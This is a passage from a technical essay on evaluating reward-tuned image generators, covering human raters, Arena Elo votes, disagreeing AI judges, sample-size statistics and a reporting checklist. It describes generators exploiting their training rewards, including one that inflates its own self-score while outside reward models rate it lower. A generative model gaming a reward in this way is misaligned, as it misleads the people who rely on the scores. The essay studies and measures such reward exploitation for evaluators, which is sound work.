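Authors can also notice damage that no questionnaire mentions. *HPSv3* compares images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 tuned on four different rewards. It reports meaningless accessories, unrequested objects and decorative spots of light when the reward was HPSv2, and much less of this when it was HPSv3.

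The observation about HPSv2 is useful, but the conclusion that HPSv3 is less open to exploitation needs independent raters, because the researchers who drew it had created HPSv3 and were showing selected examples. Hiding the model names also helps less when authors do the rating, because they already know the tuned model's style. In the smallest studies, a single author does all the rating, so inter-rater agreement cannot be measured.

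Authors are most useful before the main evaluation, when they can identify suspected faults and write clear instructions. People with no stake in the result should then judge the images.

### Public voters and Elo ratings

On a public leaderboard such as LMArena, visitors compare images from two models without seeing the models' names. The votes are cheap for a team that already has access to the site, though the team has to run its model as a live service. The prompts also come from actual users, and the person who typed a prompt knows better than a hired rater what it was meant to produce.

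The leaderboard combines votes from many pairings into a rating. On the usual Elo scale, a model whose rating is Δ points higher than another's has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

Equal Elo ratings give each side an expected score of 50%, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated side about 91%. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, with a tie usually counting as half a win.

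Ban and colleagues put their tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev on the Arena leaderboard. The base model scored 1132.8 and the final tuned model 1202.1, a difference of 69.3 points. This implies that the tuned model would win about 59.8% of comparisons with the base model. The reported margins are ±14 and ±13 points. If these are independent 95% intervals, the difference is 69 ± 19 points and the implied win rate is between about 57% and 62%.

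This is good evidence that public voters prefer the tuned model, but the comparison with the base model is indirect because each model competed against the site's whole pool. The conversion assumes that one number per model is enough to predict the result of every pairing. If the tuned model was unusually good at beating a few common opponents, its win rate against the base model could be lower than the conversion predicts.

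A more serious limitation is that a single vote doesn't record why the voter preferred an image. A difference of 69 points is 0.40 in Bradley–Terry units, the same as the overall advantage of both invented checkpoints in the section on separate questions. One of those checkpoints had become less faithful and more prone to artifacts, but the live rating would be the same for both.

The early version of the tuned model, for example, scored 1190.3, which implies a win rate of about 58% over the base model, even though the researchers had found garbled text and photographic drift at that stage of training. Voters may have seen these faults and decided that other improvements outweighed them, or the faults may have been too rare to affect the rating much. In either case, a team that looked only at the rating would not have known about them.

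Blind public votes also don't show whether a model's images have become more alike, since a visitor sees only a few at a time. They don't show how closely people looked, either. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before using Arena votes to train a reward model, so they evidently considered some of the raw votes unreliable.

That reward model creates a version of the shared-instructions problem because it was trained on about five million votes from the site where Ban and colleagues later tested their models. The test votes were new and blind, so the reward model could not have memorised them. But if Arena voters tend to overlook a certain fault, a generator tuned on their past choices can keep that fault and still get their votes. Ban and colleagues also trained versions with PickScore and don't state which reward they used for the deployed models, so it is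 unclear how far this concern applies to the live result.

### When AI judges disagree

An AI judge is a vision-language model that compares or scores images in place of a person. It can quickly apply a long list of criteria to thousands of pairs without tiring. Ban and colleagues showed their judge every pair in both orders, so testing five checkpoints on 1,000 prompts took 10,000 verdicts per training run. Few teams could collect that many human verdicts every time they changed a setting.

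The drawback is that the result can depend on the judge. Ban and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as their main judge and GPT-5.4 as a second one. For versions of FLUX.2-dev tuned only on a preference reward, the two judges gave these win rates over the base model, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Reward used alone | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena reward model | 50.7% (48.0–53.3) | 41.7% (39.4–44.1) |
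| PickScore | 46.1% (43.4–48.7) | 51.7% (49.2–54.1) |

Gemini rated the model tuned on PickScore clearly worse than the base model and the one tuned on the Arena reward about level with it, while GPT-5.4 rated them the other way round. A team using only one judge would therefore have blamed a different reward depending on which judge it chose. Neither judge provides good evidence that either tuned model improved on the base, since both figures above 50% have intervals that include 50%.

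The disagreement was larger for a second generator, Ideogram-4. One version was fine-tuned on the Arena reward combined with a score for prompt faithfulness. Its win rate over the base model was 40.1% with Gemini as the judge and 57.9% with GPT-5.4. With 1,000 prompts, a gap of almost 18 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An AI judge's choice can also change when the two images swap places. Ban and colleagues, who used Gemini as a judge, counted such a pair as half a win. They report a win rate of 64.2% and 204 clear losses for the early version of FLUX.2-dev. If the clear losses are the pairs it lost in both orders, that win rate over 1,000 pairs implies about 487 wins and 309 split verdicts, so Gemini's choice changed with the order on roughly 31% of the pairs.

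Showing an AI judge each pair of images in both orders removes most of the effect of order on the average result, but verdicts that change with the order are still uninformative. A study should report how many pairs produced these split verdicts. Many of them may be close calls, which human raters could mark explicitly with a tie button.

### AI judges against the live votes

The Arena study allows a rough comparison between AI judges and the public. The deployed FLUX.2-dev models were the early version and the final one, which averages the weights of the early version and a version trained with the fault detectors. For Ideogram-4, only an early version went live, and it scored 1223.5, 19.5 points above its base model.

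Because the study doesn't state which preference reward the deployed models used, the table gives the AI judges' win rates for both possibilities.

| Deployed model | Win rate implied by live votes | Arena reward: Gemini / GPT-5.4 | PickScore: Gemini / GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, final version | 59.8% | 66.0% / 57.2% | 62.6% / 62.3% |
| FLUX.2-dev, early version | 58.2% | 64.2% / 56.1% | 58.1% / 61.1% |
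| Ideogram-4, early version | 52.8% | 55.3% / 62.3% | 53.7% / 52.5% |

If the deployed models used PickScore, both judges came within about three points of the live result every time. If they used the Arena reward, the judges were much less reliable. Gemini overestimated the final FLUX.2-dev by about six points, GPT-5.4 overestimated Ideogram-4 by almost ten, and neither judge was consistently closer to the live result. By every figure, each deployed model beat its base, so the AI judges got the direction right for these three successful models.

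The comparison has other weaknesses. The AI judges compared each model directly with the base model on filtered prompts, whereas the public compared it with a large pool of models on the live site. Ban and colleagues also used Gemini's verdicts to choose the checkpoints, so a checkpoint that won partly because of Gemini's particular preferences was more likely to be chosen.

Gemini models also wrote the questions for the faithfulness and constraint rewards used in training, although a Qwen model answered them. A generator trained to match how Gemini interprets prompts may score higher with a Gemini judge than with people. The final judge should preferably come from a different family than any model that helped build the reward, select the prompts or choose the checkpoint.

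### What AI judges overlook

AI models judged anatomy poorly in tests by Parthasarathy and colleagues. They rendered human bodies with a 3D model, half in normal poses and half with joints bent in impossible ways, and asked whether each body was anatomically correct. Random guessing would score 50%. A human evaluator scored 78.2% on a random subset, while five general-purpose models scored between 47.7% and 52.0%. The best model trained for the task scored 57.6%.

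The models often marked valid but unusual poses, such as someone kicking a football, as impossible. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help much. The estimates were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%, so the models could apparently describe a pose but not judge whether it was physically possible.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better. Spotting a bent joint on a plain 3D figure also differs from spotting an extra finger in a busy picture. The result is a reason to test a current judge on known anatomical faults before using it, but it doesn't prove that current judges still fail.

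Good overall agreement with people doesn't rule out such a weakness. On the image pairs that the AI researchers had rated, Parthasarathy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between GPT-4o's overall ratings and the human ones. PickScore, a reward model that many teams train on, reached 0.50, so the general-purpose judge was no closer to people. AI judges and reward models are also becoming harder to tell apart, since some held-out scores, such as UnifiedReward, are themselves vision-language models.

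Fazlija and colleagues found that people noticed the alterations from all six image-editing attacks in their study, whereas GPT-4o consistently flagged only four. They recommend GPT-4o as a preliminary screen, which seems right, because the faults it flags are worth investigating but people may still notice others that it misses.

### Telling the judge what to look for

Telling an AI judge which faults to expect can make it more sensitive. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4o. Its method raises a reward by adjusting each image's starting noise, without changing the generator's weights. This is not fine-tuning, but such methods can exploit a reward in much the same way.

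The instructions told GPT-4o to choose the image that best met the reward criterion without departing from the prompt. As lower priorities, the image should not have "overly vibrant colors or extreme sharpening", should look natural, should keep its textures and should not be completely black or white unless the prompt required it. Failures to meet these lower-priority conditions are typical signs of an exploited reward. Ban and colleagues gave their judges more general criteria, such as prompt faithfulness, text rendering and overall quality (including visible artifacts).

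Zhai and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers which image they preferred, based on their "personal trade-off between prompt faithfulness and aesthetics". The volunteers' question didn't name any faults. When the reward was an aesthetic predictor, the volunteers chose MIRA's images over those of DNO, a rival method, in 80.3% of comparisons, and GPT-4o chose them in 80.0%.

That agreement is encouraging, but this was an easy case because DNO had raised the average aesthetic score from 5.4 to 9.0, often making images match the prompt less well, while MIRA had raised it only to 5.6. The human results were much closer on the larger generator SDXL, where MIRA's win rate against DNO was 55.75% with HPSv2 as the reward. The study reports no GPT-4o figure for that comparison, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o would have agreed with people when the difference was small.

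Judges can also arrive at the same win rate while choosing different images. If GPT-4o and the volunteers had each independently picked MIRA about 80% of the time, they would have agreed on only about 68% of the pairs (0.80 × 0.803 + 0.20 × 0.197). Studies that substitute an AI judge for people should report how often the two agree on individual pairs, as well as the win rate from each.

Naming specific faults in the instructions can bias the judges. Zhai and colleagues designed MIRA to avoid the listed faults, which DNO was known to produce, so the instructions favoured MIRA. Some of the conditions were also matters of taste, such as soft lighting and a dynamic composition. GPT-4o, unlike the volunteers, was also instructed to consider the reward criterion, so it had to value darkness when the method was optimising for dark images.

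A useful check is to run the judge twice on the same pairs, once with general instructions and once with the list of faults. If the tuned model's win rate falls sharply with the list, its images probably contain those faults, and people should look at the pairs where the verdict changed. The list should leave out anything a prompt asks for, because a judge told always to penalise vibrant colours would mark down a good picture of a neon sign.

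### Combining judges

For a comparison with the base model, it usually makes sense to have an AI judge screen the checkpoints first. The authors can then check a sample of wins and losses for new kinds of fault. After that, independent crowd workers can choose between the images, while trained raters inspect a smaller random subset for artifacts and missing details.

The inspected subset has to be smaller because trained inspection nearly always costs more than crowd comparison. If crowd workers cost $12 an hour and take 30 seconds per comparison, three judgments on each of 300 pairs would take 7.5 hours and cost $90. If trained raters cost $40 an hour and spend two minutes on each image, inspecting the same 600 images once would take 20 hours and cost $800. These rates are invented for illustration.

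Every kind of judge, including the AI judge, should rate some of the same pairs to show how well the cheaper judgments predict the expensive ones for the models being tested. These shared pairs should include a random sample and a separate group with known faults. If the AI judge agrees with people on the random sample but misses most of the malformed hands in the other group, the team can still use it to compare overall appeal, but people will have to check the hands.

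## How many judgments are needed and how to report them

Three crowd judgments on each of 300 pairs, as in the budget above, make 900 judgments. Whether that is enough depends on how small a difference the team needs to detect. These 900 judgments also provide less information about a model than one judgment on each of 900 different pairs would.

### The uncertainty of a win rate

In the simplest study, every comparison uses a new prompt and a new rater, and there are no ties. The comparisons can then be treated as independent. If people prefer the tuned model's image with probability p, the win rate over n comparisons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.5/√n when p is near 50%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, so a win rate of 60% in 30 comparisons is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 78%.

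A margin describes a result after the fact. Before the study, the team needs to know how likely it is to detect a difference of a given size, which statisticians call the power of the study. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

A true win rate of 60% requires about 190 comparisons, and a true rate of 55% requires about 780. This table gives both figures for common sample sizes:

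| Independent comparisons | 95% margin near a 50% win rate | True win rate a study detects with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 75% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 64% |
| 200 | ±7 points | 60% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 57% |
| 800 | ±3.5 points | 55% |

The same figures apply when tuning makes the model worse. If people truly prefer the tuned model only 45% of the time, a study with 200 comparisons has only a 29% chance of finding a significant difference.

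Ties make the margin of error smaller. If w and l are the shares of wins and losses and each tie counts as half a win, the variance of one comparison is (w + l − (w − l)²)/4. In Bhatnagar's first human check, about three quarters of the 398 comparisons were ties, so the margin is 2.4 points. Without ties it would be 4.9.

### Why several ratings of one pair are not independent

Suppose five people compare the same two pictures of a lighthouse and all prefer the tuned model's. That is strong evidence about those two pictures, but the starting noise may have happened to suit the tuned model. Five more raters can't correct for this, because they would see the same pictures.

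*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper on language models, gives a standard formula for how much repeated judgments increase the required sample. They multiply it by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average number of judgments in a cluster, such as all the judgments of one pair. ICC is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if judgments in the same cluster are no more alike than judgments in different clusters and 1 if they are identical.

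With three judgments per pair and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6. The 900 judgments are equivalent to about 560 independent ones, and the margin of error is 4.1 percentage points instead of 3.3. If the three raters always agreed, the 900 judgments would be equivalent to only 300. High inter-rater agreement suggests that the questions are clear, but it also means that extra raters add little information about the model.

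Judgments by the same rater also form a cluster, since someone who likes strong colour will favour the tuned model on many prompts. Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. With 200 judgments per rater, an ICC of 0.02 gives a design effect of 5. The same study found this in a language-model test with about 859 questions per subject. Across nine pairs of models, the median ICC was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88, and for one pair it was 31.5.

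The effect can be just as large in studies of reward-tuned generators. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tuned a video generator on feedback from a vision-language model and had 16 annotators judge 600 pairs, for 9,600 judgments. The tuned model won 29.0% of them, the base model won 17.0%, and 54.0% were ties. The tuned model's lead was therefore 12.0 points, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 19.0 after allowing for repeated prompts and annotators. If the judgments had all been independent, the margin of error would have been about 1.3 points instead of 7. They estimated the lead only as precisely as about 350 independent judgments would have.

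### Resampling by prompt

A team can get a realistic interval without estimating the ICC. The method is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the study's own data to see how much the result varies. The unit it draws must be the prompt, with everything that belongs to it:

1. Group all judgments by prompt, including those for different seeds and from different raters.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement until the sample has as many prompts as the study. Some prompts will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
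3. Compute the win rate from all the judgments of the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

In a study with three prompts and five raters, the tuned model might win 5, 1 and 3 votes, for a win rate of 60%. A bootstrap draw that contains the first prompt twice and the third once gives 13 wins out of 15, or 87%. Drawing individual votes instead would produce a much narrower range, because it treats the five votes on one prompt as if they came from five prompts. A real study needs far more than three prompts, since bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are only a few.

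When every prompt has the same number of judgments, a formula gives nearly the same standard error: the standard deviation of the tuned model's per-prompt win rates, divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

Ratings of single images need one more step, which is to subtract the base model's score from the tuned model's score for each prompt and analyse the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this question-by-question comparison for language models, and the advice carries over to images. Hard prompts lower both scores, so subtracting cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of prompts the study needs.

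Resampling by prompt treats the raters as fixed, which matters little with 150 raters but a great deal with four. A team can also resample the raters, or fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much of the variation comes from raters and how much from images. Fazlija and colleagues use such a model because each of their participants saw a different random set of images. The simple version of this model assumes that judgments are equally alike within every cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing it with a clustered standard error, which doesn't need that assumption.

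These intervals describe one checkpoint and do not account for the randomness of training. A second run with the same settings could turn out better or worse, so a claim about a training method needs several runs. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied a generator that scores its own images during training, and they trained each version in their main experiment five times. Even when they froze the part that gives the score, all five runs ended with a higher self-score and a lower average score from three outside reward models. This consistency is stronger evidence about the method than a narrow interval from one run.

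### When to add prompts and when to add raters

Suppose a study has N prompts with one pair each, and K raters judge each pair. The variance of the win rate is B/N + W/(NK), where B is the variance between pairs and W is the variance between raters judging the same pair. For a fixed total of T = NK judgments, this equals (K × B + W)/T, which is smallest when K is 1. With an ICC of 0.3, 600 judgments give these margins:

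| Prompts | Raters per pair | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | ±4.0 points |
| 200 | 3 | ±5.1 points |
| 60 | 10 | ±7.7 points |

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same result for text. At a fixed budget, studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

For a comparison with the base model, collecting judgments on more prompts is usually more useful than collecting more judgments per prompt, though *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. Its simulations, based on seven datasets, suggest that as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible than spreading the same number of responses over more items. This is probably because the paper compares AI models by how well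 their outputs match human responses, and some measures of that match require an accurate estimate of people's opinions on each item. A win rate is a plain average, so the formula above applies to it directly.

Some pairs should still have several raters, because inter-rater agreement can't be measured otherwise. Several raters are also useful for a small stress set, which may have only 20 suitable prompts, and for deciding whether a particular image contains a fault. A reasonable compromise is one judgment on most pairs and three to five on a random subset. Eldesokey and colleagues found that agreement settled at four to five annotators when the questions suited the task. They also found that 20 prompts per skill were too few for stable agreement figures and 30 were enough, but they were comparing ways of annotating, and comparing two models usually takes many more prompts.

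The total number of raters matters as well as the number per pair. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that studies need a larger budget to reach significance once the analysis accounts for how raters behave across items. Capping the number of tasks per person keeps a few people from dominating the result. Otani and colleagues set the cap at 250 in their main study, which had 148 participants.

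### Two tests of sample size

Otani and colleagues also tested how the number of prompts affects a ranking. From ratings of four older generators on 1,000 image captions, they drew n captions at random and computed each model's average scores, repeating this 500 times for each n. With few captions, the models' ranges of average scores overlapped heavily, so the ranking could change depending on which captions were drawn.

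The paper's survey section cites this experiment as showing that a stable ranking needs more than 500 samples, but its results section gives a different figure, more than 100 prompts, for reaching consistent conclusions.

Both may be right for different pairs of models. The two closest models differed by 0.39 standard deviations on how real the images looked. If their scores varied independently, a sample of 100 captions would put them in the wrong order about 0.3% of the time. The closest pair on prompt faithfulness differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so the chance of a wrong order would be about 10% with 100 captions and 0.2% with 500. A tuned model and its base model can easily be closer than two unrelated generators, so 500 captions is the safer guide for comparing them.

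The second test varied the number of raters. For 13 captions, Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings of the real photograph and 60 of an image generated by Stable Diffusion. They again drew smaller samples 500 times. With few ratings per image, the generated images sometimes scored higher on faithfulness than the real photographs, although the photographs scored higher across the full set of ratings. The problem is probably less severe for most captions, because they had picked ones on which annotators in a pilot study disagreed. With only 13 captions, even 60 ratings per image would be little evidence of how a model does on other prompts.

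One proposal for studies with few ratings is to report the effect size as well as its statistical significance, and to trust only differences above 0.5 on a five-point scale. The 0.5 threshold is cautious for claiming an improvement but poor for detecting damage, because a loss of 0.4 points would count as inconclusive.

### Choices that flatter the tuned model

If a study uses the same judgments to choose its best checkpoint and to report that checkpoint's win rate, the win rate will tend to be too high. Suppose five checkpoints are exactly as good as the base model, and each gets 200 independent judgments. The best of the five will have a win rate of about 54% on average, and there is a 12% chance that at least one will look significantly better than the base model. The effect is usually smaller because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Collecting new judgments on the same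 prompts would remove only part of the bias, so the final result needs new prompts as well.

Testing many questions has a similar effect. Three questions, four rival models and two prompt sets make 24 tests. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result in the tuned model's favour is about 46%.

Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. That result and all the remaining ones count as not significant. With three p-values of 0.004, 0.030 and 0.040, the first is significant because it is below 0.017. The second is above 0.025, so neither it nor the third is significant. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies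 this correction to every pair of models in a comparison, not just the pairs a user might want to report.

Correcting for multiple tests can also make the tuned model look better than it is, because it makes any difference harder to establish, including a loss. If a team corrects for 24 tests and finds no significant increase in artifacts, the correction may have kept a real increase from reaching significance.

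### Testing for no loss

Fazlija and colleagues warn against treating a p-value above 0.05 as proof that two sets of images look equally real. The same mistake is easy to make with a reward-tuned model, because a small study will often find no significant difference in faithfulness or artifacts even if fine-tuning has made them worse.

Their solution is an equivalence test. Before the main analysis, the researcher sets a margin within which a difference is too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. Fazlija and colleagues chose ±0.2 points on a five-point scale, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied in their first experiments.

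A team checking for damage needs only one of the two tests, because it doesn't matter if the tuned model is much better. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the team decides that a win rate down to 45% is acceptable, the margin is five points, and the tuned model passes when the whole 95% interval lies above 45%. These invented results show how this differs from an ordinary significance test:

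| Win rate | Independent comparisons | 95% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Loss of more than 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 200 | 42.1–55.9% | No | No |
| 49% | 1,200 | 46.2–51.8% | No | Yes |
| 47% | 3,000 | 45.2–48.8% | Yes, worse | Yes |
| 42% | 200 | 35.2–48.8% | Yes, worse | No |

The first row shows the typical mistake, where the study found no significant difference but the true win rate could easily be 43%. In the third row, people like the tuned model less, but by an amount the team had decided to accept.

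If the two models are truly equal, a five-point margin requires about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of passing. A ten-point margin requires about 200, and a three-point margin about 2,200. This makes a wide margin tempting, so the team should set the margin before seeing any votes and explain why users could accept a loss of that size.

Questions with many ties need a narrower margin. For example, if raters see no difference in artifacts in 80% of pairs, a tuned model that wins 5% of all pairs and loses 15% has a win rate of 45%, counting ties as half a win. That is exactly at the five-point limit, even though the model is worse three times as often as it is better. For artifacts, it is clearer to limit the share of images with an obvious fault, for example to "no more than two percentage points above the base model".

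If the tuned model must pass a no-loss test on every quality, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a model that fails any one of them fails overall. But passing all of them takes more data, because with three independent tests at 80% power each, an undamaged model would pass all three only about half the time.

Chen and Pan make a joint claim of this kind, although with automatic benchmarks. One version of their method queried outside reward models on only about one in 32 training images, yet on two benchmarks and two generators it scored higher than a method that queried them on every image. They claimed only that it was no worse, within a margin, on all four comparisons, which is more careful than claiming four improvements. They also decided in advance that a drop of more than 4.0 points on GenEval would count as harm from exploiting the frozen self-score, and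 the actual drop was 7.6 points.

### What studies report

Readers can check all this only if a study gives the necessary details, and many don't. This table shows how many of the 20 papers with a human evaluation, out of the 37 that Otani and colleagues surveyed in 2023, gave each detail:

| Detail | Papers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Instructions to raters | 5 |
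| Number of ratings per sample | 4 |
| Payment | 3 |
| Requirements for raters | 2 |
| Inter-rater agreement | 0 |

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that some forms of preference tuning push a generator away from the kinds of images it learned to make. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs of images ranked by text-recognition accuracy, and proposed ThermoDPO to limit this drift. At the usual guidance scale, a rival method, FlowDPO, raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 8.68 to 6.83. ThermoDPO raised both, to 0.87 and 9.46.

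For the human evaluation, one of the paper's authors compared images for the first 30 prompts of the test set and judged each comparison once. The author judged text accuracy and visual quality separately and could declare a tie. According to the paper, the new method was consistently better than competing methods on visual quality and "competitive" on text accuracy.

This is very little evidence. With 30 prompts and no ties, even a 20–10 result is not statistically significant, and the only rater had a stake in the method. The claim that the method is "competitive" is especially weak, because 12 wins, 12 losses and 6 ties would be consistent with a true win rate as low as about 34%. The paper deserves credit for disclosing who did the rating, printing the exact instructions and showing the interface. Its account of the training data is less clear, because it describes 1,000 training prompts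 as taken directly from DrawBench, which has only 200.

*HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, compared two versions of the generator Qwen-Image, one tuned on HPSv3 and the other on the new reward. Twelve annotators chose between images for 100 prompts, and the version tuned on the new reward won 77.5% of the time. The description doesn't specify how many people judged each pair, but at least some pairs must have had more than one judge, because 100 votes can't produce 77.5%. Even if the study contains only 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about eight points, so the lead is real. But the comparison didn't include the base model, and a single question covered both faithfulness and overall quality.

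| Study | Prompts or pairs | Judgments of each comparison | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manifold Drift* | First 30 test prompts | 1 | One author |
| *HPSv3++* | 100 prompts | Not specified | 12 annotators |
| Chen and Pan | 100 prompts drawn at random | 3 | Four blinded non-authors, one later excluded |
| *Diffusion-DRF* | 600 pairs | 16 | 16 annotators |

Chen and Pan excluded one rater for failing too many catch trials, which are test questions with an obvious answer. They had fixed the threshold beforehand, which prevents a team from seeing the results and then finding a reason to drop a rater who disliked its model.

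*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports its human evaluation more fully, although it studies ways of using more computing to generate each image, not fine-tuning. Its appendix gives the number of prompts (553), images (8,295), ratings (24,885) and annotators (249), along with the recruitment rules and the full instructions. It also reports that all raters gave the same answer for 80.3% of the images. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because three raters who each answered "yes" at random 90% of the time would all agree on 73% of images. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for such chance agreement.

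### A reporting checklist

This list extends Otani and colleagues' reporting template with items specific to reward-tuned models. Most of the answers fit in a single appendix table.

- Which checkpoint did the team test, how did it choose that checkpoint, and on which prompts? How many training runs does the result cover?
- Was the base model in the comparison? What were the guidance scale, sampler, number of steps, resolution and prompt rewriting for each model?
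- Where did the prompts come from, how many did the team remove and why, and how do they relate to the training prompts?
- How many images did each model generate per prompt, did the models share seeds, and did raters see every image?
- How many pairs, judgments and raters were there? How many people judged each pair, and what was the largest number of judgments by one person?
- Who were the raters, how did the team recruit, screen and pay them, and were any of them authors? Did they know which model made an image?
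- What were the exact questions, answer options and instructions, in what order did they appear, and what did the screen look like?
- What rules did the team set for excluding raters or answers, and how many did it exclude?
- What were the wins, ties and losses for every question and every opponent, including the unfavourable ones?
- What is the 95% interval for each result, and does it allow for repeated prompts and raters?
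- What was the inter-rater agreement on each question, and which measure did the team use?
- Which question was the main one, what loss was acceptable on the others, and did the team decide this before collecting votes?
- Where can readers find the prompts, images and individual judgments?

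## Cases in which raters saw damage that held-out scores missed

To check whether a held-out score missed damage from overoptimization, a reader needs the training reward, the held-out score and a human comparison with the base model, all for the same checkpoint. Many studies leave one of these out, but Wang and colleagues report all three for their method GDRO, with a user study providing the human comparison.

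### The votes on GDRO

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, on text-recognition accuracy using two main methods. Flow-GRPO generates new images throughout training. For GDRO, they generated and scored 16 images per prompt in advance and trained only on those. GDRO measures how much better the tuned model predicts the noise added to each image than the base model does, and training moves the images' ranking on this measure closer to their ranking by reward. They also added a term that helps the model reproduce the highest-scoring image, because without it the model became less likely to generate even that image.

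In the user study, 21 people judged 20 randomly chosen sets of four images for text-rendering prompts. Each set had one image from the base model, one from GDRO and one from each of two Flow-GRPO checkpoints, an early one (step 160) and a late one (step 400). All methods used the same seeds. For each set, raters picked a winner on text accuracy, on prompt faithfulness and on general quality. That makes 420 votes per question, and the published percentages all convert to whole votes:

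| Model (text reward) | Text accuracy | Prompt faithfulness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.58) | 8 (1.90%) | 112 (26.67%) | 139 (33.10%) |
| GDRO (0.87) | 23 (5.48%) | 139 (33.10%) | 142 (33.81%) |
| Flow-GRPO, early (0.87) | 16 (3.81%) | 71 (16.90%) | 75 (17.86%) |
| Flow-GRPO, late (0.95) | 26 (6.19%) | 40 (9.52%) | 34 (8.09%) |
| Tie between the tuned models | 347 (82.62%) | 58 (13.81%) | 30 (7.14%) |

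Wang and colleagues take the ties on text accuracy to mean that the three tuned models spell about equally well, regardless of their rewards. In one of their examples, GDRO's text was correct but so slanted that the software gave it 0.50. Flow-GRPO's larger, straighter text scored 1.0 but dominated the picture.

They may be right about the spelling, but 20 prompts are too few to establish it. If each text were either perfect or unreadable, a difference of 0.08 in reward would affect fewer than two of the 20 sets. Most votes would then be ties even if the late checkpoint spelled better, and it did get more votes than any other model. The damage from the extra training is clearer, since quality votes fell from 75 for the early checkpoint to 34 for the late one.

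The tie option covered only the tuned models. A rater who found all four texts correct presumably also chose the tie option, so the base model's eight votes don't show how often its text was wrong.

### The held-out scores for the same models

The held-out score was UnifiedReward, which rates images from 1 to 5 on alignment (the match with the prompt), coherence and style.

| Model | Alignment | Coherence | Style |
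|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.2572 | **3.7617** | **3.2577** |
| GDRO | 3.2764 | 3.7433 | 3.2366 |
| Flow-GRPO, early | **3.2882** | 3.7335 | 3.1770 |
| Flow-GRPO, late | 3.1164 | 3.7140 | 3.0533 |

UnifiedReward gave the early Flow-GRPO checkpoint the highest alignment score, which suggested a slight improvement in how well the images matched the prompt. However, raters picked this checkpoint for faithfulness much less often than they picked the base model.

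The other two scores, coherence and style, reflected the damage. On both, the base model scored highest, followed by GDRO, the early Flow-GRPO checkpoint and the late one. The quality votes gave nearly the same order, with GDRO and the base model about level. By the late checkpoint, all three scores had fallen below the base model's, so only one score missed the damage, and only at the early checkpoint.

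It is harder to tell from the scores how serious the damage was. At the early checkpoint, style had fallen by 0.081 and coherence by 0.028, on a scale that spans four points. Wang and colleagues call these drops severe, but few readers would guess from a drop of 0.081 that raters would pick the model for quality about half as often as the base. GDRO's style score also fell, by 0.021, but it lost no quality votes. The study reports no confidence intervals for the scores, so the smallest differences may be noise.

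### Whether vote splitting explains the gap

Raters chose one winner out of four, so models with similar images could split the vote, most likely the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints. If everyone who picked the late checkpoint had picked the early one instead, the early one would have 111 votes for faithfulness, against 112 for the base model, and 109 votes for quality, against 139. Vote splitting could therefore explain almost all of the base model's lead on faithfulness, but not its lead on quality.

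The base model probably lost votes in the same way. GDRO keeps most of the detail in the base model's pictures, so the two often look alike. Adding up the votes for each pair of similar models removes much of the problem:

| Models | Prompt faithfulness | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and GDRO | 251 (59.8%) | 281 (66.9%) |
| Both Flow-GRPO checkpoints | 111 (26.4%) | 109 (26.0%) |

Raters clearly preferred the kind of picture that the base model and GDRO make. This doesn't establish whether they would prefer the base model to the early checkpoint in a direct comparison, because nobody recorded the second choice of the raters who picked GDRO. If the odds between the base model and the early checkpoint stayed the same without the other two models, the base model would win about 61% of the time on faithfulness and 65% on quality. These figures are only a rough guide, because that assumption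 tends to fail when images are similar.

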